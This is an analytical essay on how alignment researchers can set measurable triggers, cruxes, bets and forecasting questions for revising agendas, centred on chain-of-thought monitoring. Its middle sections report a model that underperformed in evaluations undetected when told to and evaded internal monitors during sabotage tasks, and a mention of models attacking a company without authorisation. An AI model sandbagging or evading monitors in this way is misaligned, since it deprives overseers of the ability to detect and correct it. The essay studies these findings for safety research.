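Albanie's definition of the paradigm is too loose to make a good trigger. A better starting point is what the plan's methods need from the paradigm. Albanie said that the team's work on oversight implicitly assumes something about how developers train models. Overseers, with help from AI, judge a model's actions, and training pushes the model towards the actions they approve of. This shapes only what the model learns in training. The assumption could therefore read: "The most capable systems will acquire nearly all their abilities in training that overseers can supervise." Turned into a trigger with a response, it might become:

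> This commitment applies if, before the end of 2030, an outside evaluator finds that a copy of one of the three most capable models scores at least 15 percentage points higher after 30 days at work than a fresh copy does, on a broad test that neither has seen. Within 60 days of that finding, the head of the safety team will publish a list of the methods in this plan that no longer cover such models. The team will start no new projects on those methods until an outside reviewer has responded to the list.

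The figures are invented. People could reasonably argue for others, and can do so more honestly now than after the result is known. Shah and colleagues state the general assumption and broadly describe failure. The comparison between two copies, the threshold, the evaluator, the deadline and the responsible person are additions.

The trigger would miss some paradigm changes, such as a shift to Albanie's rule-based systems, so a plan would need several triggers. It could also give a false alarm if the working copy had only picked up facts that happened to help in the test. Because the trigger starts a review and pauses only new projects, a false alarm would delay those projects by a few months. The trigger depends on developers giving an evaluator access to a model that has been working for a month. Anthropic instead reduces its dependence on any one assumption by planning for several scenarios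 of how difficult alignment will be.

### Double crux and lists of cruxes

A team that has never disagreed about an assumption may not know which sign to watch for. CFAR's double crux method uses disagreement to find one. Each person lists their cruxes, and the two look for a question on both lists. If they disagree about the terms of that question, they repeat the exercise one level down until they reach something they could check.

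Suppose one researcher thinks a developer should keep investing in chain-of-thought monitoring and a colleague thinks it should stop. The first would change her mind if a model could do harmful work without writing down its plan, or if a better kind of monitor became cheap. The second would change his if developers agreed on a standard for readable reasoning, or if monitors still caught a model that was trying to evade them. Their double crux is the question that her first condition and his last nearly share, which is whether a leading model, told to evade its monitor, can finish a difficult act of sabotage undetected. The crux list contains the other conditions and the names of the people whose minds they would change.

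Adding probabilities shows where they disagree. She is 80% confident that monitoring deserves the investment. Her confidence would fall to 30% if the model could evade the monitor and rise to 90% if it could not. For these figures to average out to 80%, she must think there is a 17% chance that the model can evade the monitor. He is 25% confident, and would move to 10% or 70%, which implies a 75% chance. They would respond to the evidence in similar ways and differ mainly about what the test will show. They could now run the test or bet on its result, as the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did over one of their disagreements about AI.

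A crux list includes the signs that would change two researchers' minds, sometimes in measurable form, but leaves out what they would do in response, so both could change their minds and keep their projects.

Researchers more often publish how much their views have changed after they have seen the evidence. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a forum post, does this with numbers. Scheming means that an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. The post puts the chance of scheming in the first systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold at about 15%, down from the 25% or so that its author "might have guessed in 2022". This change implies that the evidence is about 1.9 times as likely if such systems do not scheme as if they do. Others can dispute that ratio, which makes the post more useful than a vague report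 of being less worried. The post also says that its reasons apply, at least partly, as long as developers use anything like current techniques, even if readable reasoning stops mattering. This helps readers judge which changes in AI would not overturn the estimate. But the author gave the 2022 figure in hindsight, so nobody can check how the author would have judged the same evidence beforehand.

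### Which methods would survive a change

How strict a trigger should be depends on how much of an agenda would still be useful after the paradigm changed. For example, the first dangerous AI might gain most of its abilities by adding to a memory, or learn to pursue goals before it learns much about the world.

Evaluators could reuse most of their behavioural tests after a paradigm shift, including automated ones in which one AI system probes another, but the scores might be misleading. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that generalises differently from its training.

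Some researchers deliberately train models to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour and practise detecting it. They could repeat these experiments on almost any system they knew how to train. They would have to collect new results, but they would already know which questions were worth asking. In the new system, the artificial misbehaviour might be a better or worse match for real misbehaviour than it is in current models.

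Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to judge. Many of its methods break a network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at any moment. There is a general reason to expect this to work on other systems, which is that a system with broad knowledge never needs all of it at once. Different systems may also learn similar internal representations because they learn about the same world. If so, researchers could translate the internal states of an unfamiliar system into concepts that they had already found in language models. This remains a hypothesis. (Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from sparse autoencoders, a well-known tool of this kind, while working on language models.)

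Monitoring of written reasoning would transfer worst, since the new system might write nothing down.

Aligning language models could also help indirectly, because developers will probably use these models to build and test their successors. A trustworthy model could monitor its successor, while an untrustworthy one could sabotage the work. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep aligning language models even if they expect the danger to come from something else. One drawback is that help from language models might also let developers build the successor sooner.

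These differences change the threshold for leaving. In the earlier worked example, the current agenda was worth 2 units if AI turned out not to be LLM-like, and a researcher with no switching cost should leave once she thought this more than 54% likely. If enough of her work transfers to make the agenda worth 5, the threshold is 70%, or 90% with a switching cost of 2. If nothing transfers, it is 47%, or 60% with the same switching cost. So if new evidence makes a researcher 63% confident that AI won't be LLM-like, she should leave if her methods would become useless, even with a switching cost of 2, but stay if she designs behavioural tests. People who study monitoring have the most reason to write down their triggers.

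### The conditions for reading a model's reasoning

Korbak and colleagues distinguish hard tasks, on which a model has to write down its steps, from easier ones, on which it tends to write them down but doesn't have to. They trust monitoring of this written reasoning more on the hard tasks, because on the easier ones a model might stop writing out its reasoning when it has a reason to hide something.

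They describe four ways in which the method could fail:

- Developers could rely so heavily on reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results that the model's reasoning drifts away from ordinary language.
- Developers could reward the reasoning directly, for being short or inoffensive, say, and so make it a poorer guide to how the model reached its decision.
- They could do the same indirectly. If training rewards answers that look good, the habit can spread to the reasoning, because the same network produces both.
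- New architectures could let models reason in their internal numbers.

Only the last of these would usually pass for a paradigm change, and on Albanie's definition even that would not.

Korbak and colleagues want researchers to measure how readable each model's reasoning is, how much the model can do without it, whether changing the reasoning changes the answer, and how often monitors catch planted misbehaviour. They also want developers to publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and to consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Developers might go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training, or accept a small loss of monitorability if the training method greatly improved the model's alignment.

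The paper sets no level of monitorability at which a developer should stop. Korbak and colleagues say, with good reason, that it is unclear what level would be sufficient. A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the developer can easily ask the model to try again, and a monitor that does well on ordinary tests can fail against a model that is trying to evade it. A single number would be wrong for many uses, but a developer could still have set one for its own monitor and use.

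| Document | Assumption stated | Sign named | Measurable | Response named | Someone accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues on the paradigm | Yes | Broadly | No | "Reconsider" | No |
| Shah and colleagues on continuity | Yes | Yes | Partly | A pause, according to Albanie | No |
| Schulz on monitoring | Yes | Broadly | No | "Pivot" | No |
| *Thinking about reasoning models* | Partly | Only afterwards | Belief only | No | No |
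| Korbak and colleagues | Yes | Yes, four | Yes, without a limit | Publish and weigh | No |

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's March 2026 post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a measure called controllability, which is how well a model can change the way it writes its reasoning when told to. Controllability was low across leading models. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning will have difficulty misleading a monitor.

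Six months later the figure had risen sharply. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports results from Astra's system card, which cover more than 13,000 tasks. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is often a word or part of one), Astra followed instructions to modify that reasoning in 60.9% of cases. The rate was 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

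OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September as the company released Astra, reports that the model is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

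This would have helped settle the double crux in the invented example. But both researchers could still have claimed that "sometimes" and "certain sabotage tasks" supported their view, because they had not agreed on a success rate or on which tasks counted as difficult.

OpenAI did much of what the 2025 paper had asked. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper asks developers to report such changes, and the system card does report one. The paper also allowed developers to weigh monitorability against alignment, and OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. But if the flagging system relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would also receive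 fewer flags.

With the March measurements, a researcher could have written a precise trigger: "If a leading model's controllability at this length passes 25%, I will stop treating written reasoning as a main safeguard." Astra's score of 60.9% would have met that condition. It is easy to choose 25% knowing that score, but in March she would have had to guess. Astra would also have met a threshold of 50%, but not one of 70%.

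### What researchers who rely on monitoring did next

None of the people Kahn quotes said they were abandoning chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and that strengthening it was a core goal of OpenAI's research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with technical specifications. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

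OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misalignment to cover all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, which takes considerable computing power. It said the results showed the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and according to Financial Express it is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is much more pessimistic and predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its current job.

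*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), by Pachocki and colleagues, studied the cause of the decline by measuring controllability and how well models reason without a chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, worked on the study while at OpenAI. The team found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can increase controllability. The team calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

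Better pretraining and more reinforcement learning are advances within the current paradigm, so a researcher who had promised to stop working on monitoring models' written reasoning when the paradigm changed could see her method fail without her condition ever being met. Her condition should have named something the method needs, such as a model's inability to do dangerous work without writing down its reasoning, and a way to measure it.

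On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will examine the internal workings of models during training. Another, Apollo Research, where two of the 2025 paper's co-authors worked, will spend four months testing four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

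*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, is more critical. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The article reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Apollo can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, and can explain how any redactions limit them. Apollo's test has a stated claim, an outside judge and a deadline, and none of the earlier documents had all three. But the disclosure terms govern only what Apollo may publish, and do not commit OpenAI to act if the claim turns out to be false.

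## Bets and prediction markets on a change of paradigm

Two people who bet on a claim agree on its terms before the result is known, and the loser has to pay. Hardly any of the plans described so far bind their writers that much. Researchers have bet on whether parts of AI's current paradigm will last, and people trade on and forecast the same questions on public websites. An alignment researcher can therefore look up the odds that outsiders give to an assumption like her own, though these are useful only if the two assumptions closely match.

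### How opinions become a probability

Even a bet between two people implies a probability. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000 if the market has not crashed by the end of 2026, and Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000 if it has. Both would break even if the probability of a crash were 5,000/30,000, or 16.7%. If each is betting to win, Remmelt puts the probability above 16.7% and Marcus puts it below, but the bet does not show how far apart they are. They count the market as having crashed if at least two of three company revenue figures fall below a stated level.

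A prediction market lets many people bet on the same event. A YES share pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If a share costs 0.64, someone who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to gain 0.16 per share, so she buys, which raises the price. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely buys NO shares at 0.36, which lowers the YES price. People treat the price where trading settles as the event's probability. On Manifold, a large prediction market, people trade with play money. A trader with a bigger balance can move the price further.

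On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, people enter a probability and stake nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the published figure as a "wisdom of crowds" combination of everyone's forecasts. The platform's scoring rewards honesty. Under a logarithmic score, someone who gave an event probability q receives ln(q) if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. A forecaster who believes 70% and enters 70% expects a score of −0.61. If she enters 90% instead, she expects a lower score of −0.76.

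### The Frankle–Rush wager

The best-known bet on AI's paradigm is about the transformer. Transformers rely on attention, which lets the model use information directly from earlier pieces of text as it processes each new one. The computation required grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have long looked for an alternative that needs less.

Jonathan Frankle, a computer scientist who later became chief AI scientist at Databricks, bet Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, that transformers would keep their lead. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that copies the wager, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" is still the state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027.

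Rush explained his side of the bet to Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. He had become interested in S4, a state-space model that reads text in order and carries forward a compressed summary, whereas a transformer looks back at the text itself. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing important in the core design was different. He wondered whether the next five years would be the same.

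By October 2022 he thought he would lose. He said developers of very large models avoid risky design changes because they have to plan years ahead. Chip makers then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes alternatives even harder to explore. He had bet as an optimist about science, hoping that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 in a lab with a fairly small budget, could come up with something radically new. So his side of the bet was a poor guide to his forecast, and a stated probability would have been better.

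Frankle was still confident in November 2024. The full title of a podcast episode from that month, *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle* (2024), includes "Why New Model Architectures are Unlikely". According to TubeGraph's automatic summary of the conversation, he argues that good architectures take about a generation to find and feels "very good" about the bet.

Most of the evidence favours Frankle. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey of alternatives to full attention, reported no known model in the top ten of a leading chatbot ranking that had replaced it, even in part. The alternatives had been adopted mainly on phones and other small devices, where memory and power are scarce. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, likewise judged classic transformers still the best across text and code. Astra's recurrent depth reuses the same layers, a design Frankle could reasonably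 call transformer-like. Companies disclose little about their best models, so the two men may have to settle the bet on incomplete information.

### Why forecasts of the same proposition differ

Manifold's traders put the chance that Frankle wins at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus were much surer. The Metaculus question *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), written by the users will_aldred and elifland, asks about most language benchmarks on the same date. Its combined forecast was 72% in October 2024, later rose to 90%, and reached 98% by late 2025.

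Other questions help explain the gap. The AI researcher Leo Gao wrote Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* to detect a shift as large as the one from earlier recurrent networks to transformers. Under his rules, an architecture still recognisable as a modified transformer counts as a transformer, and a result too close to call resolves in transformers' favour. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) ran for more than five years, until December 2025. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* covers images and other data as well as language. Under its rules, hybrids, which combine attention with mechanisms that need less computation, do not count as a loss of dominance.

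| Question | Chance that transformers still lead | Date of forecast | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle–Rush proposition, Manifold | 64% | April 2026 | 129 |
| Frankle–Rush proposition, Metaculus | 98% | Late 2025 | 20 |
| End of 2025, Gao's market, Manifold | 97% | December 2025 | 70 |
| December 2025, Metaculus | 94% | Late 2025 | 66 |
| End of 2027, hybrids allowed, Manifold | 85% | April 2026 | 6 |

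In April 2026, Manifold's traders thought transformers were more likely to dominate through the end of 2027 than to lead on January 1, 2027. The two markets differ most obviously in how they treat hybrids, but they also cover somewhat different fields, and the second had only six traders.

On the market that copies the wager, one trader asked whether hybrids such as the model Jamba would count as transformer-like, and the comments contain no ruling from Frankle or Rush. Another trader did ask Rush about mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of a network work on each piece of text, and Rush reportedly answered that such a model is a transformer if its parts are. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 50% chance that an ordinary transformer leads on the day, a 48% chance that a hybrid does, and a 2% chance that something else does. If the first is sure that hybrids count as transformer-like,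 that forecaster should put the chance that a transformer-like model leads at 98%. If the second thinks there is only a 30% chance that hybrids count, that forecaster should put it at 50% + 0.3 × 48%, or about 64%.

The figures in that example are invented, but hybrids have become serious contenders. In May 2026, Manifold traders put the chance of a significant advance in frontier architecture by the end of 2026 at 28%, in a market where hybrids qualify. One trader pointed to Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which replaces 92% of the attention layers with state-space layers and, according to the trader, matches leading transformers on several tests at three times the speed.

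Traders' reluctance to lock up their stakes explains less. Suppose a trader can grow her play money by 20% a year on quick questions and is 98% sure that Frankle will win. With nine months to run, she should buy YES until the price reaches about 85%. For this reluctance alone to stop her at 64%, she would have to expect returns of about 76% a year elsewhere. The delay matters far more on long questions. With four years to run, the same trader should stop buying at 47%, so a market's price can be near 50% even when its traders are almost certain of the answer.

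Few people were correcting the price either. Manifold's count of traders on the wager rose by only three between August 2025 and April 2026, so some of those who set the price may have stopped paying attention. Metaculus had only 20 forecasters. There is little reason to trust either probability to within ten points, and differences in the questions' wording probably explain more of the gap than differences in what the forecasters knew.

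### Why "still a transformer" is a poor trigger

If Rush won, few alignment researchers would need to change their plans for that reason alone. None of Schulz's three conditions for monitoring mentions attention, and a state-space model pretrained on text and rewarded for solving problems step by step could meet them all. Evaluators could also give it the same behavioural tests. Interpretability researchers whose tools examine attention would lose the most.

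A bet can also miss a change that matters for alignment, which is the worse error. Astra became substantially harder to monitor without any change that would clearly lose Frankle his bet. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a post about alternatives to today's models, discusses techniques that let a model learn while in use. Some of them, such as test-time training, can be added to existing transformers, and others need a new architecture. If a transformer kept learning after release and acquired most of its dangerous abilities then, Frankle would win, but Google DeepMind's overseers would have lost the supervised training that their methods depend on.

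So the wager's outcome is weak evidence about most agendas. Suppose a monitoring researcher gives Rush a 10% chance of winning if models are about to stop reasoning readably, and a 6% chance if they are not. A win for Rush would then have a Bayes factor of 1.7 and raise the researcher's estimate that monitoring will fail from 30% to 42%. That is still below the 54% that the researcher in the earlier example would need before changing agendas, even if switching took no effort.

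A market on the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as people across most tasks, is closer to what alignment researchers want to know. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a hybrid as a transformer if attention accounts for more than half of the parameters in the machinery that moves information between pieces of text. If outsiders cannot find that out, the answer depends on how the developer describes the product. In February 2026 the price was 44%, down from 51% three weeks earlier. A researcher who had promised to act when it fell below 50% would have been responding to a few trades on a definition that hardly matters to her work.

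### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on a narrower question, and Christiano wrote down in advance how the answer would change his mind. In November 2021, they had argued about whether AI would advance smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps. They looked for events to which they gave different odds, and found few that would resolve in time. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the best school pupils attempt six problems.

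*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and set a rule for choosing that problem.

He then wrote what a gold medal would do to two of his beliefs:

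- His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would rise from 25% to 40%.
- His probability of a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from modest to overwhelming capability, would rise from 30% to 50%.

In odds, the first update is from 1:3 to 2:3, a Bayes factor of 2, and the second is from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.3. With his 8%, the first factor implies that he thought gold was about 13% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and 6% likely if it was not.

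He said less about how his estimates would change if no AI won gold, but the change follows from his numbers. Four years without a gold medal should have lowered the 25% to 23.7% and the 30% to 28.3%. These drops are small because he already thought a gold medal unlikely, whereas a win would have changed his estimates a lot.

Christiano also said how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he would gain one bit (a factor of two) if an AI won it. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. After a gold medal, someone who had trusted the two equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. A commenter thought this far too strong, since neither man had studied the problem for long, and proposed a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours' thought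 by each man, while people wanted to compare their whole views of AI.

### What happened in 2025

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. One commenter on Christiano's post thought the announcement came close to meeting the terms of the bet but did not yet meet them, and another thought it did. Christiano could have kept arguing, because the contest that prompted the bet required developers to release their AI publicly before the first day, a condition Yudkowsky had objected to from the start. Instead Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold market on the question resolved to YES.

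The discussion under the post records his concession but no revised probabilities for 2040 or for a hard takeoff, though he may have revised them privately. By then his promise was hard to apply, because 25% and 30% were his beliefs in early 2022 and he had since seen more than three years of other evidence. If that evidence had already raised his 25% to 50%, moving "to 40%" would have made no sense. A promise to double whatever odds he held at the time would have taken him from 50% to 67%.

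His rule on lesser medals created another difficulty, because he wrote that a silver medal would not lead him to make any of these updates. In 2024 two specialised Google programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems, a silver-medal score. Suppose this raised his probability of a gold the next year to 50%. If he kept his belief about 2040 at 25% and still intended to go to 40% after a gold, he would have had to fall to 10% without one. It would have been more sensible to make part of the update in 2024 and a smaller one in 2025.

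Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals themselves were almost uninformative. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen rated five of the 2025 problems 25 or below and the sixth 50, which his scale calls "brutal". Only one other contest since 2000 had so many easier problems. The new systems solved the five easier problems and failed on the sixth. Earlier systems had already solved harder problems than those five, with a Google model solving one rated 30 that May and AlphaProof solving one rated 40 the year before. Epoch AI concluded that the new systems were more reliable, since each had one attempt and made no logical slips, but that they had shown no new kind of ability.

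Epoch AI's argument doesn't show that Christiano chose his Bayes factors badly. Epoch AI compared the result with what people knew in June 2025, while he had compared it with what they knew in early 2022. Most of the surprise came between those dates, from results nobody had bet on. The result was also more favorable to him than the single bit suggests. By his own rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was the sixth, which no AI solved. He had foreseen that an easy year could decide the bet, which is partly why he gave gold a higher probability than solving the hardest problem.

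Researchers who use a bet as a trigger can avoid some of this by agreeing in advance what the result will mean. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas bet $256, payable to charity, on a conjecture about AI-written proofs that exploit flaws in Lean, a program for checking proofs. They agree that a YES would signal serious misalignment and an urgent need to strengthen Lean, and disagree only about how likely a YES is. Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on what a gold medal would show about sudden jumps, the subject of their dispute.

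### Locked-up stakes, doubtful rulings and refunds

In the first weeks of the Olympiad market, a trader who had bet the price down from 58% to 40% said he thought the bet was a bargain but expected his money to be stuck for years. Someone from Manifold suggested four possible remedies. The site could lend traders a small amount without interest on each first bet, or lend against the value of long-term positions. It could open short-term markets on what the long-term market's price would be at an earlier date, although these reward guessing what other traders will do. It could also charge a fee on idle balances, which would make holding a long-term bet relatively cheaper.

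None of these would help with bets on catastrophe. Christiano's views implied a higher chance than Yudkowsky gave that the world economy would double in some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano offered to bet on such fast growth, but found it unsatisfying that he could hardly pay out until just before the end, and on rather arbitrary conditions. People who expect AI to kill everyone cannot collect if they are right, so market prices will tend to understate how likely they think this is, though they can still bet on earlier signs.

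Market creators also have to rule on cases they did not foresee. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* defines "transformer-like" component by component and leaves its creator alone to judge which model is the most capable. This makes the market quick to resolve, but traders must then forecast one person's judgment as well as the technology.

Another weakness of thin markets as triggers is that anyone who wanted to start or prevent a review could move the price at almost no cost. Manifold traders answering the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's question *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use* gave an 80% chance that the best AI at the start of 2027 would be recognisably like the language models of 2024, and a 52% chance for the start of 2030. The 2030 figure comes close to a forecast of a paradigm change,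 but four traders had set it, with a total of 72 units of play money.

Conditional markets seem well suited to advance commitments because their prices estimate the probability of one event given another, but traders can have little reason to take part when the condition may take decades to resolve. If the condition fails, the site cancels the trades and returns the stakes. The market on the first AGI, for example, refunds everyone if there is no AGI by 2049. A trader who thinks the probability is 60% and buys at 44% expects to gain 36% if AGI arrives and nothing otherwise, and she may have to wait two decades for either result.

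A pair of conditional markets could supply the two probabilities behind the Bayes factor of a sign that monitoring is about to fail. But the markets would have to run until it was clear whether monitoring had failed, and by then the researcher would no longer need them. The Forecasting Research Institute instead puts conditional questions to panels of forecasters. Conditional prices also mislead people who treat them as advice. Suppose market prices imply that accidents are more likely if a funder closes its monitoring programme. That may only be because traders expect the funder to close it after seeing monitoring fail, in which case keeping it open would not prevent the accidents.

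### A question that could start a review

A group that works on monitoring written reasoning could avoid most of these faults with a question such as this one, whose figures are invented:

> Before 1 July 2028, will Apollo Research, or another outside evaluator listed with this question, report that a leading model, told by testers to evade its monitor, completed at least 20% of a set of sabotage tasks undetected? A leading model is the most capable one that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sells to outside customers when testing starts. The set must have at least 50 tasks, each taking a skilled person an hour or more. The monitor must read all of the model's written reasoning, and may raise false alarms on at most 1% of honest runs. It may read translations of the model's internal states only if the evaluator had the translating tool before testing began. If no listed evaluator publishes such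 a test, the answer is "untested". Three named people outside the group will rule on doubtful cases within 30 days.

The group would promise to begin a review within 60 days if the answer is YES or "untested", and to start no new monitoring projects until it has published the outcome. "Untested" has to trigger a review too because a lack of tests is no evidence that monitoring works.

The question does not mention transformers, so hybrids cannot make it ambiguous, and it covers failures that arise from ordinary scaling as well as those that follow a new design. Because of the clause on translation, nobody could dismiss a YES by saying that a better translator was coming, as Schulz's plan allowed. Apollo's present work for OpenAI might not settle the question, because Apollo might report undetected attempts without giving a rate. With a deadline in mid-2028, a trader who can earn 20% a year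 elsewhere would lose much less by waiting for the question to resolve than on a four-year question.

The group should publish its probability of a YES and the factor by which a YES would multiply its odds that monitoring will fail as a main safeguard, and invite critics to do the same. If the group says 15% and a critic says 60%, the critic gains two bits on a YES and the group gains 1.1 bits on a NO. Both sides would then have something to lose, whereas Christiano stood to gain only an eighth of a bit from being right for four years.

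## Experiments on whether cruxes change minds

Christiano calculated how much an Olympiad gold medal would change his beliefs, but he did it alone and for a single contest. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has run two experiments in which participants looked for events that would change their minds about AI and estimated by how much.

The first was an adversarial collaboration, which *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term. Each side shows that it can describe the other's view fairly, often under a neutral umpire, and both then agree on what data would change their minds. Neuroscientists have used the method to test rival theories of consciousness.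 Psychologists have used it to test whether people's politics predict how readily they revise their beliefs, and *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2026) concludes that broad claims of a strong link are probably unwarranted. FRI's participants could not run an experiment on whether AI will destroy civilisation, so they had to look for events to watch for.

### Eight weeks of argument

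The dispute came out of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated the risk of various catastrophes. Superforecasters are generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for concern.

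Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants (AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well) whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse of the economy or population lasting at least a million years. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

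Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Staff turned 33 of the best into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more polished questions. Nearly all the questions concerned events that might happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it occurred. Staff then calculated how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not occur, since the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the person's current estimate.

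The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of those six attributed their change to the political and public reaction to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out, so the debate explains even less of the change than one would infer from the medians. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error.

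Rosenberg and colleagues think that misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because the sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. The groups agreed more about the distant future than one would expect from the headline figures. The median concerned participant saw a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, and the median sceptic saw a 30% chance.

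### Measuring a crux

To compare questions, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a number for how much an answer would move someone. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the candidate crux. If a person's probability of U moves from q to r, the size of the move is

KL(r, q) = r log(r/q) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the improvement in logarithmic score that she would expect from forecasting r instead of q, if r is right. The value of information (VOI) of a question is the average size of the move over the possible answers:

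VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × KL(P(U | not-C), P(U))

The published figures use base-10 logarithms. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%.

The researcher in the earlier worked example was 30% confident that powerful AI would not be LLM-like. She gave a certain sign a 28.5% chance of appearing, and would raise her confidence to 63% if she saw it and lower it to 17% if she did not. These two changes have sizes of 0.101 and 0.020, so the sign's value of information is 0.285 × 0.101 + 0.715 × 0.020, or 0.043. Learning the truth for certain would have a value of 0.265, so the sign gives her 16% of the most she could learn.

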